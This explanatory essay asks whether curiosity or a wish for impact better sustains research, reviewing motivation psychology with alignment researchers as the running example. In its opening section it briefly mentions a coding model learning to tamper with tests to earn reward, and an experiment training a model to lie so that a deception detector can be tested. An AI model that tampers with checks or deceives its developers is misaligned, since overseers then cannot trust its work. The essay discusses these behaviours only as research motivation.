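# Curiosity and impact as motives for research: which one sustains good work?

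## The question and the theory of motivation behind it

Two of the most common motives for research are curiosity, the wish to find something out for its own sake, and impact, the wish to do work that benefits the world. The nearest term in psychology for the impact motive is prosocial motivation, the wish to benefit others. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how motives like these affect how long people stay with a task and how well they do it. Their findings are relevant to AI alignment, a young field that many people join because they fear what will happen if the work isn't done.

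### AI alignment and backchaining

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing in their goals directly, and they get whatever behaviour earned the reward. A coding model rewarded when its program passes the tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. Tampering is a nuisance in a weak system. Many alignment researchers expect far more capable systems, and they worry that the wrong goal in one of those could cause irreversible damage, including human extinction.

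A worry of that size pulls in people who would never have picked the subject otherwise. Tsvi, who writes about such risks on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), set down a typical conversation with a newcomer. The newcomer plans to learn machine learning. Tsvi asks what made the subject interesting, and gets a piece of reasoning in reply: deep learning may be on the last stretch towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, so one had better understand it and try to contribute. Then Tsvi asks what the newcomer has been thinking about for fun. It turns out to be a video of an octopus making an odd swirling movement. The newcomer loves animal behaviour, and has stopped thinking about it in order to study machine learning. (The dialogue is a composite, so it records one observer's impression of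 a pattern and tells us nothing about how common the pattern is.)

The newcomer is backchaining, which means choosing what to work on by reasoning backwards from an end goal to the steps it needs. An invented but realistic chain, from the end goal down to one week's experiment, might run like this:

1. People should stay in control of AI systems that are more capable than they are.
2. For that, developers must be able to tell, before they release a system, whether it is deceiving them.
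3. For that, they need a detector that works on the system's internal computations, since its words may mislead.
4. To trust such a detector, someone has to try it on models whose lies are already known.
5. So this week a researcher trains a small model to give false answers about geography, fits a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, and checks whether the classifier still catches the lies when the subject changes to medicine.

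A chain like this gives a researcher a reason to do step 5 rather than the thousand other experiments that would be equally easy to run, and some protection against working for a decade on a problem whose solution helps nobody. But every link is a judgement that could be wrong. If each of the four links below the end goal has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the whole chain has about a 41 percent chance of holding. Someone who works only for the end goal depends on every link, so if they come to doubt step 3, they lose their reason for this week's experiment. A researcher who simply wants to know why the classifier fails on medicine still has a reason to run it even if step 3 is wrong.

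### Motive and method

It is easy to take backchaining for a motive. It is a method. It explains how a researcher came to have this problem on the desk, and it leaves open why they work on the problem once it is there. Motive and method vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | The researcher reached the problem by backchaining | The researcher reached the problem some other way |
|---|---|---|
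| Mainly curious | Takes up the lie detector because a safety plan calls for one, then can't leave alone the puzzle of why it works on geography and fails on medicine | Notices that a small network does arithmetic by a strange route, and spends three months working out the route |
| Mainly wants impact | Finds lie detectors dull and builds one anyway, because developers need it | Already knows cryptography, looks for a use of it that would make AI safer, and settles on protecting a model's files from thieves |

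Arguments about backchaining tend to leave out people who fall in love with a backchained problem. In *Componential Theory of Creativity* (2012), Teresa Amabile, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, tells how the electronic ink in early e-readers was invented. In 1995 the physicist Joe Jacobson finished his book on a beach and had nothing else to read. He wanted a book that could receive its text wirelessly, and spent the afternoon reasoning back from that to pages made of two-toned particles that electrical signals could turn into images. Two students, Barrett Comiskey and J. D. Albert, then ran experiment after experiment until they had a working prototype in January 1997. Amabile offers the three as a model of people gripped by their work. This is a single case, picked because it succeeded, and she describes the drive as a wish to make something "both astonishing and practical",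 which has a little of both curiosity and impact in it. Still, it is enough to show that a problem can come from a practical goal and fascinate the people working on it.

The cryptographer in the table is also easy to overlook. The cryptographer uses what Tsvi calls forward chaining, which means starting from what one can already do and looking for the good it might bring about. On Tsvi's account, both forward chaining and backchaining begin with a way one wants the world to go. So the impact motive and backchaining don't require each other.

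Suppose a researcher backchains for a year and loses interest. Perhaps the researcher was never interested in this sort of work and was motivated only by the end goal. Perhaps the chain happened to end at a tedious problem, when a neighbouring problem from the same chain would have been absorbing. Or perhaps the trouble was the guilt and urgency that came with the goal. The sensible remedies are, respectively, a change of field, a change of problem, and a change in how the researcher relates to the goal. Comparing people who backchain with people who don't wouldn't settle the cause, because those who care most about impact are presumably also the most likely to backchain, so a difference between the groups could come from caring about impact or from backchaining.

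Psychologists draw a similar distinction between a goal and a person's reasons for pursuing it. Two people can pursue the same goal for quite different reasons, and most of the theory below is about those reasons. Sezer (2024) reviewed a large literature on them, looking most closely at tests of the self-concordance model, a theory of how people's motives for their goals affect their well-being.

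### Persistence, quality and quantity

Persistence is how long a person keeps working at a task, a problem or a career. In a laboratory study, it may mean spending a few more minutes on a puzzle. For a scientist, it may mean spending a third year on an unfinished proof, or staying in the field at all. A motive that keeps someone working late into the night may not keep them in the profession for decades.

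*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) has usable definitions for the other outcomes. It defines performance as behavior that others can observe and evaluate, and divides it into quality, such as how good a student's presentation was, and quantity, such as the number of boxes a worker assembles. Cerasoli and colleagues expected interest in the work to matter more for quality, because tasks judged by quality tend to be more complex, require more skill and personal investment, and leave less room for outside control. Assembling boxes takes only focused, structured effort, which a person can supply without being interested in the task.

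Research contains both. Running the lie detector on forty versions of the same model is closer to boxes. Seeing that its failure on medicine is a clue about how models store falsehoods is the sort of insight that makes work deep, and no one can produce it by spending more hours on a fixed routine. Psychologists have no agreed measure of depth, and the closest things they measure are quality and creativity. Amabile defines creativity as producing something both new and appropriate to an open-ended task, and researchers often score it by having experts rate the products independently. *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012) gives .70 as the usual minimum for agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method makes expert opinion the standard, which is a weakness in fields like alignment, where experts disagree about what good work looks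 like.

None of this measures whether the problem was worth solving. A researcher may work on a question for twenty years and write excellent papers about it, and the answer may help nobody. For someone who backchains, whether the answer helps is the whole point, and a finding that curious people do better work cannot settle that. Psychology can show only how working from one motive rather than another affects a person's persistence and the quality of their work.

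### Self-determination theory

Most of this research applies or challenges self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s. In *Self-determination theory and work motivation*, Gagné and Deci (2005) recall that the theory grew out of early studies in which tangible rewards made people less interested in a task, while praise made them more interested. Psychologists call the loss of interest after a reward the undermining effect, and they have argued for decades about its size. Deci and Ryan's explanation was that people who work for a reward, to a deadline or under surveillance feel less that they are acting by choice. Praise does not have this effect when it only tells people that they are good at something.

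Most of life consists of tasks people don't enjoy, and the next step was to ask why people do those. The chapter *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) clearly states the textbook split, in which extrinsic motivation is work, a means to some further end, and intrinsic motivation is play, an end in itself. That split puts an engineer who inspects bridges because she cares whether they fall down in the same category as one who inspects them because his boss is watching. Deci and Ryan thought this was a mistake. They kept intrinsic motivation, doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and divided extrinsic motivation according to how far people experience the reason as their own.

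*Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes the resulting scale, which runs from outside pressure to interest. The theory's researchers publish questionnaires to place people on that scale. The reasons for doing homework below come from the school version in *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), and the researcher's reasons are invented to match.

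| Motive | Why a researcher runs this week's experiment | A pupil's reason for doing homework |
|---|---|---|
| External | The grant requires it | "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't" |
| Introjected | They would feel guilty spending the week on anything else | "Because I will feel bad about myself if I don't do it" |
| Identified | They hold that the result is important | "Because it's important to me to do my homework" |
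| Intrinsic | They want to see what happens, and enjoy finding out | "Because it's fun" |

A person with introjected motivation has taken in a demand without accepting it as their own, and enforces it on themselves through guilt, shame or threatened self-esteem, without pressure from anyone else. With identified motivation, the person agrees with the demand. Ryan and Deci add integrated motivation, for a value that also fits with the rest of what the person cares about, but many questionnaires leave it out because people's answers don't distinguish it from the neighbouring types. Someone with no reason to do the activity is amotivated.

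The most important division on the scale is between introjected and identified motivation. External and introjected motivation are together called controlled motivation, while identified and intrinsic motivation are together called autonomous motivation. Working out of guilt therefore counts as controlled, like working because a boss demands it, while working from a sincere belief that the work matters counts as autonomous, like working out of fascination. The two autonomous motives still differ, because people who act from interest find the activity engaging, while people who act from value think it worthwhile and may not enjoy it at all. Ryan and Deci are clear that most deliberate behaviour has several motives at once.

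According to the theory, where someone falls on the scale depends on how well three psychological needs are met. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own. Competence is the sense that one can succeed and improve, and it grows with well-judged challenges and useful feedback. Relatedness is the sense of belonging among people who respect and care about one. When a setting meets these needs, people stay intrinsically motivated and come to adopt worthwhile demands as their own, but they act more out of pressure when it thwarts them.

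Ryan and Deci hold that a person with no options can still feel autonomous if they accept the value of the one thing available or find it interesting. So backchaining to a single problem need not damage a researcher's motivation. Competence is a greater concern. A researcher building the lie detector in step 5 quickly learns whether it works, but gets almost no feedback on whether it makes step 1 more likely. If they judge their success by step 1, they may go years without learning whether they are any good at it. The effect on relatedness depends on the group. A close group with a shared purpose satisfies the need, but the same need becomes a source of pressure when people feel they must earn their place by working on the approved problem.

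The theory predicts that autonomous motivation goes with better performance and controlled motivation with worse. Thibault Landry, Gagné and colleagues, in *The Relation Between Financial Incentives, Motivation, and Performance*, state this as two hypotheses about the workplace. They add that controlled motivation is less sustainable because it draws on sources outside the person. Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, collected 60 meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies of the same question, and concluded that they support the scale of motives and the role of the needs. That is a great deal of evidence, but Ryan is a founder of the theory, and the reviewers did not register their plan in advance. But anyone can check the meta-analyses they collected.

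Psychologists usually report the strength of such relations as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Ryan and colleagues cite benchmarks on which .10 is a small effect, .20 a medium one and .30 a large one. Even a correlation of .30 between a motive and an outcome accounts for only 9 percent (.30 squared) of the differences between people in that outcome. The remaining 91 percent comes from factors such as talent, training, colleagues, luck and measurement error.

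### Where the impact motive belongs

Two people who say they do alignment research for the impact, because AI might kill people, can belong at different points on this scale. One who considers the work important has identified motivation, which the theory predicts will last. One who would feel guilty doing anything else has introjected motivation, which the theory predicts is much less likely to last.

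The theory's questionnaire on why children help others includes this split. Children rate possible reasons for helping someone in distress. "I think it's important to give help when it's needed" counts as identified, while "I'd feel bad about myself if I didn't" and wanting people to like them count as introjected. The parallel in alignment would be someone who works on a problem mainly so that respected colleagues will approve. The questionnaire has no intrinsic subscale, on the grounds that people learn to help by taking in values and don't do it naturally. That is a strong assumption, and psychologists who study means and ends have a reason to reject it, discussed below.

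The effects of the two kinds of impact motive should diverge over time. *A Review and Empirical Comparison of Motivation Scoring Methods* (Howard, Gagné and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Pelletier, Fortier, Vallerand and Brière followed competitive swimmers. Swimmers with more introjected motivation, which includes guilt, were more likely to still be swimming after one year, but not after two. External pressure made no clear difference in the first year but was associated with dropping out by the second. If researchers are like these swimmers, a one-year fellowship will be too short to distinguish guilt from commitment.

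Howard and colleagues report, however, that introjected motivation, the kind driven by guilt, is associated with effort and job satisfaction as well as with burnout and anxiety. They also cite a meta-analysis in which introjected motivation had a correlation of .60 with both identified and external motivation, which is very large by the benchmarks above. People who think a cause is important also tend to feel bad when they neglect it, so conviction and guilt will usually occur in the same researcher, in proportions that vary from person to person.

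### The relative autonomy index

To deal with the proportions, researchers often boil a person's answers down to one number, the relative autonomy index. They average the answers for each kind of motive, and then weight the averages according to their place on the scale. *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* give the formula as:

index = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

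Two hypothetical alignment researchers, Anna and Ben, rate their reasons for doing research on a scale from 1 to 7. Both score 6 for identified motivation and 2 for external. Anna scores 6 for intrinsic and 2 for introjected, while Ben scores 2 for intrinsic and 6 for introjected.

Anna: 12 + 6 − 2 − 4 = 12

Ben: 4 + 6 − 6 − 4 = 0

The gap of twelve points is considerable, since scores can range from −18 to +18. Anna and Ben value the goal equally, with 6 each for identified motivation. Eight of the twelve points come from Ben's lower interest in the work and the other four from his guilt. According to the theory, Anna should do better work and last longer, and asking them how much they care about AI risk would not have predicted this.

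A single score hides which motives produced it, as two more researchers show. Carla is moderately curious and doesn't think her work matters much. She scores 4 for intrinsic motivation, 2 for identified, 2 for introjected and 1 for external. Dev is convinced that his work matters but is mostly bored by it, and his scores, in the same order, are 2, 6, 2 and 1. Carla's index is 8 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 6, and Dev's is 4 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 6. To learn whether curiosity or the impact motive sustains good work, one would want to compare people like these two, but the index gives them the same score. Worse, the index has an answer to the question built into it, because its formula gives interest twice the weight of conviction.

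Howard and colleagues found no published evidence for those weights. They cite work by Sheldon and colleagues, who found that several versions of the index, including one without weights, predicted outcomes equally well. Since the weights don't affect how well the index predicts outcomes, its success is no evidence for the ranking. When researchers have examined the motives separately, the ranking doesn't always hold. Howard and colleagues report that identified motivation mattered at least as much as intrinsic motivation for job proficiency, proactivity at work, school performance and voting.

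They also measured how much information the single score loses. Using six samples with more than 2,600 people, including Belgian employees, Australian volunteers, and Canadian pupils and athletes, they predicted the same outcomes first from the separate motives and then from the index. On average, the index explained 66 percent as much of the differences between people as the separate motives did. Using two scores, one for autonomous and one for controlled motivation, explained 75 percent as much. Even the separate motives explained only about 19 percent of the differences, and many of the outcomes were self-reports, which tend to agree with a person's other self-reports. None of the samples consisted of scientists, but the lesson about method applies to them too. A study that reports only an index, or only "autonomous motivation", doesn't distinguish Carla from Dev.

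The theory and its questionnaires also classify curiosity inconsistently. Ryan and Deci count activities that spring from curiosity as prime examples of intrinsic motivation. On the school questionnaire, however, the intrinsic items are all about fun and enjoyment. "Because I want to understand the subject" counts as identified motivation, as do wanting to learn new things and answering a hard question to find out whether one is right. A mathematician who finds a problem maddening, gets no fun from it for months and has to know the answer anyway would be classified as acting from values. Other questionnaires draw the line elsewhere; the one for adult chemistry students has an item about finding chemistry interesting. So when a study reports that identified motivation did well, it is worth reading the items before crediting the impact motive.

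### Rival predictions

Self-determination theory is mostly about whether people keep going and feel well, while Amabile's theory is about whether they come up with anything new. She holds that creative work needs four things: skill in the domain, habits of mind that favour new ideas (independence, a tolerance for ambiguity, some discipline), motivation that comes from the task itself, and surroundings that support all of this. Interest alone is not enough. If she is right, the newcomer who switched from octopuses to machine learning gave up a subject that interested them and, quite possibly, years of knowledge about animals, and would have to make up for both.

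In 1983, Amabile claimed that intrinsic motivation helps creativity and extrinsic motivation harms it. By 1996 she had softened this claim. She still held that extrinsic motivation does harm when people experience it as a bribe or an order, but she argued that it can help when it confirms their competence or lets them go deeper into work that already excites them, for example by paying for better equipment. She calls this motivational synergy. Malycha and Schafmann, who studied consultants, use the term "synergistic extrinsic motivators" for outside factors with such a positive effect. Amabile and Pillemer acknowledge that Eisenberger and Cameron, among others, have challenged the importance of intrinsic motivation, but judge that most of the evidence supports it. Their judgment is not independent, since the principle is Amabile's.

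The impact motive has no fixed place in this scheme. Amabile's list of extrinsic motivators consists of promised rewards, surveillance, competition, evaluation and requirements to do a thing in a certain way, and doesn't include wanting to prevent a catastrophe. By her own test, the effect of a concern for impact should depend on how it reaches the researcher. If it comes with a budget and a sign that the work is good, it should add to curiosity. If it comes with a recurring demand to show that the current project is the most useful one available, it looks a lot like evaluation. In *When Rewards Kill Creativity*, Sawyer writes that people who think about the verdict while they work shift their attention from the process to the endpoint, and their thinking narrows. The impact motive may also contribute to creativity, since a creative product has to be useful as well as new. Amabile and Pillemer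 report Grant and Berry's finding that the wish to benefit others strengthens the link between intrinsic motivation and creativity.

Fishbach and Woolley argue in *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation* that an activity is intrinsically motivating to the extent that doing it and reaching its goal feel like the same thing, whether that goal is fun, money or other people's welfare. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, call this means-ends fusion and treat it as a matter of degree. They name four things that produce it: the activity and the goal have occurred together many times, the tie between them is unique, the two seem alike, and the goal follows quickly.

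On this account, wanting to help can be as intrinsic as wanting to know. A nurse who calms a frightened patient sees the help happen as she gives it. So the missing intrinsic subscale in the children's questionnaire looks like a mistake. But the lie-detector experiment does poorly on all four conditions when the end goal is a safer world in which humanity survives. The researcher has never seen a classifier followed by a safer world. The experiment also serves other goals, such as a publication and a job, and a safer world needs many things besides the experiment. Fitting a classifier to answers about geography doesn't resemble humanity surviving, and any payoff would come years later. If the goal is instead to find out whether the classifier works on medicine, the answer comes within days. This is an inference from the theory, and the four conditions may not carry equal weight, but it suggests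 why the same experiment might interest a curious researcher and bore one who thinks only of the end goal.

The theory also makes a claim about timing. Fishbach and Choi (2012), in *When thinking about goals undermines goal pursuit*, argue that when people attend to what an activity is for, it seems more valuable but feels less pleasant. Because value matters while people are planning and enjoyment matters once they have started, people who focus on the goal should be keener to begin and quicker to stop. This pattern would be easy to miss in a field with plenty of recruits. More recently, *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* has applied the same idea to New Year's resolutions, which people make with conviction and often drop by mid-February.

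None of this fits easily with self-determination theory, which holds that giving people reasons is good for them. Ryan and Deci advise teachers to explain why required work is worth doing, and cite a diary study in which students found science lessons more interesting when the teacher gave reasons, offered choices and took up their questions. The teacher did these things together, so the study can't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Perhaps a reason helps most when a task is dull, because people have no other motive to do it, and does harm mainly when they already enjoy the task.

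The theories make different predictions about a researcher like Dev, who is convinced that his work matters but is mostly bored by it. Self-determination theory predicts that his conviction will keep him going. Amabile would expect solid work from him but few new ideas. Fishbach and Choi would expect him to sign up eagerly and then lose motivation. Someone like Anna, who enjoys the problem and also believes that it matters, is a harder case. In self-determination theory, her belief is a second autonomous motive, and strengthening it should do no harm. For Amabile, the effect would depend on whether Anna experiences the belief as encouragement or as a test that each project must pass. If Fishbach and Choi are right, a manager who keeps reminding Anna what the work is for will shorten the time she is willing to spend on it, even if she agrees.

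## Controlled experiments

When scientists enjoy their work and do it well, the enjoyment could be a cause of the good work or a result of it. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the motive of randomly chosen people and comparing their work with everyone else's. Psychologists have mostly done this in two ways. Some offer people a reward for something they already like doing and see whether they still like it afterward. Others show people who benefits from their work and see whether they keep at it longer.

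### Paying people to do puzzles

Around 1970 most psychologists held that people do more of an activity when rewarded for it and gradually return to their old level when the reward stops. Edward Deci suspected that they would end up below that level. Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, tested this on 24 students who fitted blocks together to match drawings in three sessions on different days. Halfway through each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext, telling the student that they could do more puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else. An observer secretly timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles. Deci used this time as his measure of intrinsic motivation, since nobody was asking or paying the students to do puzzles during the break. In the second session he paid one group a dollar for each puzzle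 they solved, and in the third he told them that the money had run out.

The paid students spent much less time on puzzles in the last break than in the first, while the unpaid students changed less. In a second laboratory experiment, also with 24 students, Deci gave praise instead of money. The praised students stayed interested, while the others lost some interest.

Deci also tested payment at a college newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks, and then the payments stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved and tended to miss more shifts. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is doubtful, because people may also write quickly to finish sooner.

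An experiment with eight people in two teams is weak evidence, and the laboratory studies are not much stronger. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, point out that the first puzzle result was only marginally significant and that the groups differed before anyone was paid. They think a leading journal would reject the paper today. This is a real concession, since Richard Ryan is a founder of self-determination theory. A later direct replication, again with 24 students, found that interest fell in both the paid and unpaid groups, and did not support Deci's conclusion.

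Better evidence came from other laboratories. In 1973 Lepper, Greene and Nisbett chose nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity, and promised some of them a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, when no award was offered, these children spent significantly less time drawing than children who had never been told about one. In 2010 Murayama and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played a game most of them enjoyed, trying to stop a stopwatch at the right moment. One group earned money for each success, and the other received a comparable sum as a surprise afterwards. The group that had played for money then chose to play less in their free time than the other group. In a second session without pay, they also had less activity in the brain regions that respond to reward. Both groups had received money, so the difference must come from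 what they thought they were playing for.

### How large is the undermining effect?

By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, and psychologists disagreed about what they showed. In *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), Eisenberger and Cameron argued that the harm was largely a myth. They relied on a meta-analysis of 96 experiments by Cameron and Pierce, in which rewards of all kinds reduced the free time people spent on the task by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. But that average doesn't show whether to offer prizes, because it combines praise, which increased free time on the task by 0.38, with tangible rewards, which reduced it by 0.21.

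Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They said Cameron and Pierce had entered some numbers wrongly and miscategorized some experiments. The two teams' figures for free time are below, in standard deviations. The categories match only roughly.

| What people received | Eisenberger and Cameron | Deci, Koestner and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.38 | +0.33 |
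| A promised reward for taking part | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| A promised reward for finishing or solving | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| A promised reward for doing well | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.28 |

An effect of −0.36 means that the average rewarded person goes back to the task about as much as someone 36th from the bottom in a group of 100 unrewarded people. The difference is noticeable, but many rewarded people still go back to the task more than many unrewarded people do.

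Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, accused their critics of withdrawing or failing to defend many of their own earlier claims. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, published another meta-analysis and concluded that rewards do not generally harm intrinsic motivation. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that this analysis seemed to have the same kinds of errors as the earlier ones. Ryan and colleagues' statement that nobody mounted a significant challenge to the 1999 figures is therefore one side's view.

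Both sides find that praise helps. They also find that an expected, tangible reward that depends little on performance reduces the time people later choose to spend on an interesting task. They disagree about the rewards in the middle of the table, which include the one in Deci's own experiment, where people earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Eisenberger and Cameron had only eight experiments with rewards for solving, and the plausible values for the effect ranged from −0.32 to +0.08, so their result is consistent with a fair amount of harm or with none.

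They also offered other explanations for the drop. Children who have just drawn a lot for a prize may be tired of drawing for a while, and someone who has just stopped being paid a dollar a puzzle may be briefly annoyed. Tiredness can't easily explain the nursery-school result, since the test came days later, but annoyance is harder to rule out. Eisenberger and Cameron cite four studies that rewarded people over many sessions and then watched them over many more without rewards. None found a lasting drop, though the designs were unusual and, without comparison groups, could miss slow changes. Still, of all the claims in the case for undermining, the claim that it lasts has the least evidence behind it, and it matters most for research careers.

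### Publication bias

Researchers know that journals prefer striking results. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) looked for the effects of this preference in 1,568 estimates, from 44 economics studies, of how paying people affects their performance. Small studies produce noisy estimates, which have to be large to reach statistical significance. If insignificant results tend to go unreported, the small studies that remain will report bigger effects than the large ones. Cala and colleagues fitted a line relating the estimates to their noise, then used it to predict the result of a study with no noise. The predicted effect was about zero for field experiments and a correlation of 0.07 for laboratory experiments, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.14. Several other correction methods gave similar results.

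These economists measured how well people perform while money is on offer, whereas Deci measured what people choose to do after it is gone. So a result near zero in economics neither confirms nor refutes the undermining effect. But the effect may be smaller than reported. Cala and colleagues note that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses had corrected for publication bias. They also cite a survey of 82 papers on related questions in which the typical experiment had 15 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, which is twice the size of the −0.36 that Deci, Koestner and Ryan reported for completion rewards. If small studies were published mainly when their results were significant, the true undermining effect is smaller than they reported. Nobody can say how much smaller without knowing which results went unpublished,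 and journals have published findings of both harm and no harm in this dispute.

### Thinking about the verdict

Free time measures whether people want to continue, not how good their work is. In one experiment on creativity, Amabile and her colleagues let schoolchildren use a camera if they agreed to make collages and stories afterwards. Judges rated their work as less creative than that of children who had made no such bargain. In another, Hennessey and Amabile had children paint and then make collages. Half of the children heard a favourable evaluation of their painting in between, and they made less creative collages. On the figures above, this praise should have helped, but apparently it also led the children to expect their collages to be judged.

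Amabile's 1985 experiment comes closer to the question of motives in research, because it changed only what adults committed to a craft were thinking about. The participants were 72 young adults who were seriously involved in creative writing, and each wrote two short poems. Before the second poem, one group filled in a questionnaire about inner reasons for writing, such as enjoying self-expression or playing with words. Another group filled in one about outside reasons, such as impressing teachers or making money from a bestseller. A third group got no questionnaire about reasons. The groups' first poems were equally creative, but the second poems by the group asked about outside reasons were significantly less creative than those of the other two groups.

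None of these writers received or lost anything, so neither annoyance nor tiredness explains the result. A few minutes of thinking about outside reasons for writing lowered the quality of their poems. Those reasons were approval and personal gain, not a wish to move or help readers, which limits what the experiment shows about impact. Thinking about inner reasons also did not produce clearly better poems than thinking about none, perhaps because people who write poetry already have those reasons in mind. If researchers are similar, telling curious scientists to be curious will do little, but surrounding them with talk of citations and funding may do their work some harm.

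Eisenberger and Cameron also replied on creativity, arguing that people rewarded for being original learn to be original. Most of these experiments had promised a reward once, for simple work or without requiring any particular standard. In a 1960 experiment by Maltzman, students who won approval for each new word they associated with a familiar one later thought of more original uses for everyday objects. As Eisenberger and Cameron acknowledge, the approval also told the students what the experimenter wanted, so the study can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the information. Either way, the effect depends on what is rewarded, so paying researchers for each paper teaches them to produce papers.

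### Paying people to help

Rewards may also undermine the impact motive. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, toddlers aged about 20 months saw an adult drop something or fail to reach it, and they tried to help nearly 90 percent of the time. The experimenters gave some toddlers no response, thanked others, and gave the rest a cube that worked a jingling toy, saying "for this, you get a cube". When the children had another chance to help, those who had earned cubes helped less than the others.

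Toddlers who help almost every time, but help less once they are rewarded with a jingling toy, look very much as if they have an intrinsic motive to help. Anyone who sets research prizes or bonuses therefore has reason to worry about their effects, even on researchers motivated by impact. A researcher who took up AI safety out of concern and now competes for a bonus may come to feel that they do the work for the bonus. However, a research bonus is very different from a jingling toy, and nobody has run the experiment on researchers.

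### The callers who met a student

In the best-known attempt to raise the impact motive, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007, *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*) studied 39 callers in a university's fundraising office who phoned former students to ask for donations. The work is monotonous, and most calls end in a refusal. The callers earned incentive pay for the money they raised. Part of the donations went to scholarships, but the callers never met any of the recipients.

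Grant and colleagues arranged for 17 of the callers to meet a scholarship student. A manager took them into a break room in groups of four to eight and gave them a letter in which the student described how his scholarship had improved his life. After five minutes the student came in, and the callers asked him about his classes, how he had got the scholarship and what he would do after graduating. Five minutes later the manager ended the session, telling them to remember on the phone that "this is someone you're supporting". Another 12 callers read the same letter and spent the second five minutes discussing it among themselves. The remaining ten worked as usual. The office's system recorded each caller's minutes on the phone and donations for one week before the visit and another week a month after it.

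| | Minutes on the phone, before → after | Dollars raised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Met the student (17) | 108 → 261 | 186 → 503 |
| Read his letter (12) | 143 → 147 | 252 → 254 |
| Neither (10) | 120 → 179 | 232 → 261 |

A month after a ten-minute session, the callers who had met the student exceeded the pooled average of the other two groups by 1.01 standard deviations in time on the phone and 1.08 in money raised. Effects in workplace experiments are rarely so large. The difference in phone time means that the average caller who had met the student would have spent longer on the phone than about 84% of the others.

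The study has several weaknesses, some of which Grant and colleagues point out. It was small, and callers were not individually assigned to the three groups at random. Those who turned up during the four shifts when the student was free met him, and Grant and colleagues randomly split the callers on the other shifts between the other two groups. Any difference between the shifts was therefore also a difference between the groups. The callers who met the student also had the lowest averages beforehand, though not significantly so, which left them more room to rise. Only 33 of the 39 callers have phone records for both weeks. Callers who had neither letter nor visit increased their time on the phone by about an hour, or half, which just missed statistical significance. Compared with that group, the visit added about an hour and a half a week, not the two and a half hours that the before-and-after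 figures suggest. The increase in money raised is harder to explain away, since neither comparison group raised much more than before.

Grant and colleagues followed this up in the laboratory. They asked 30 students to edit job-application letters by a student called Eric, who was really working for the experimenters. Half of the editors had first chatted with Eric in the corridor for about four minutes, on topics such as housing, sports and the weather. These editors worked for an average of 31 minutes, compared with 24 for those who had never seen him, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they were having an effect on him, and this feeling statistically accounted for most of the difference in time.

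The next experiment, with 122 students, removed the conversation. Eric either stood silently at the door, handed over a form and left, or did not appear. Grant and colleagues also varied how much the editing mattered. Eric's form said either that he needed a job to pay his rent and stay in college, or that he wanted some extra spending money. Students who had seen Eric and read that he was struggling worked for an average of 30.5 minutes. The other three groups averaged between 25.8 and 27.0 minutes. Students who knew he was struggling but had not seen him worked the least.

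In two of the three experiments, a good reason alone had no measurable effect. The letter in the fundraising office described how the callers' work had changed somebody's life, but their hours stayed almost the same. That fits Fishbach and her colleagues' idea that people are drawn to an activity when its goal feels close to it, although liking or duty towards someone they have met would also explain it.

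When researchers recently repeated 274 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences, only about half held up, and small studies with very large effects need the most caution. Two later experiments found effects in the same direction as the callers study. In 2008 Grant had fundraising callers read stories by people whom the scholarships had helped, and they later raised more than callers who had read about how the job might benefit the callers themselves. Reading was enough here, contrary to the letter result, so it is unclear whether workers have to meet the people they help. In 2013 Nicola Bellé, who had no part in the original study, reported a randomised experiment with 90 nurses at a public hospital in Italy. Nurses who met people their work helped improved more in persistence and output than a comparison group did.

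### A purpose for dull schoolwork

A stranger's need to pay rent can keep students working at a tedious editing job, and a larger purpose may similarly keep them at tedious study. David Yeager and colleagues tested this in 2014 in four studies with more than 2,000 adolescents and young adults. In the first, a survey, high-school students who wanted to learn so that they could contribute to the world stayed longer at a boring task when something more tempting was available, and were less likely to have dropped out of college many months later. These students may also have differed from their peers in other ways that explain the results. The other three studies were experiments.

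In one experiment, high-school students did a single short session designed to get them thinking about how learning could help them do good for others. Over the following months, their mathematics and science grades improved slightly compared with those of students who did a different exercise. In another, undergraduates who had thought about such a purpose worked more deeply through tedious revision questions. In a third, the purpose kept people going as a task became increasingly boring. Wanting an interesting or enjoyable career did not reliably have these effects on its own.

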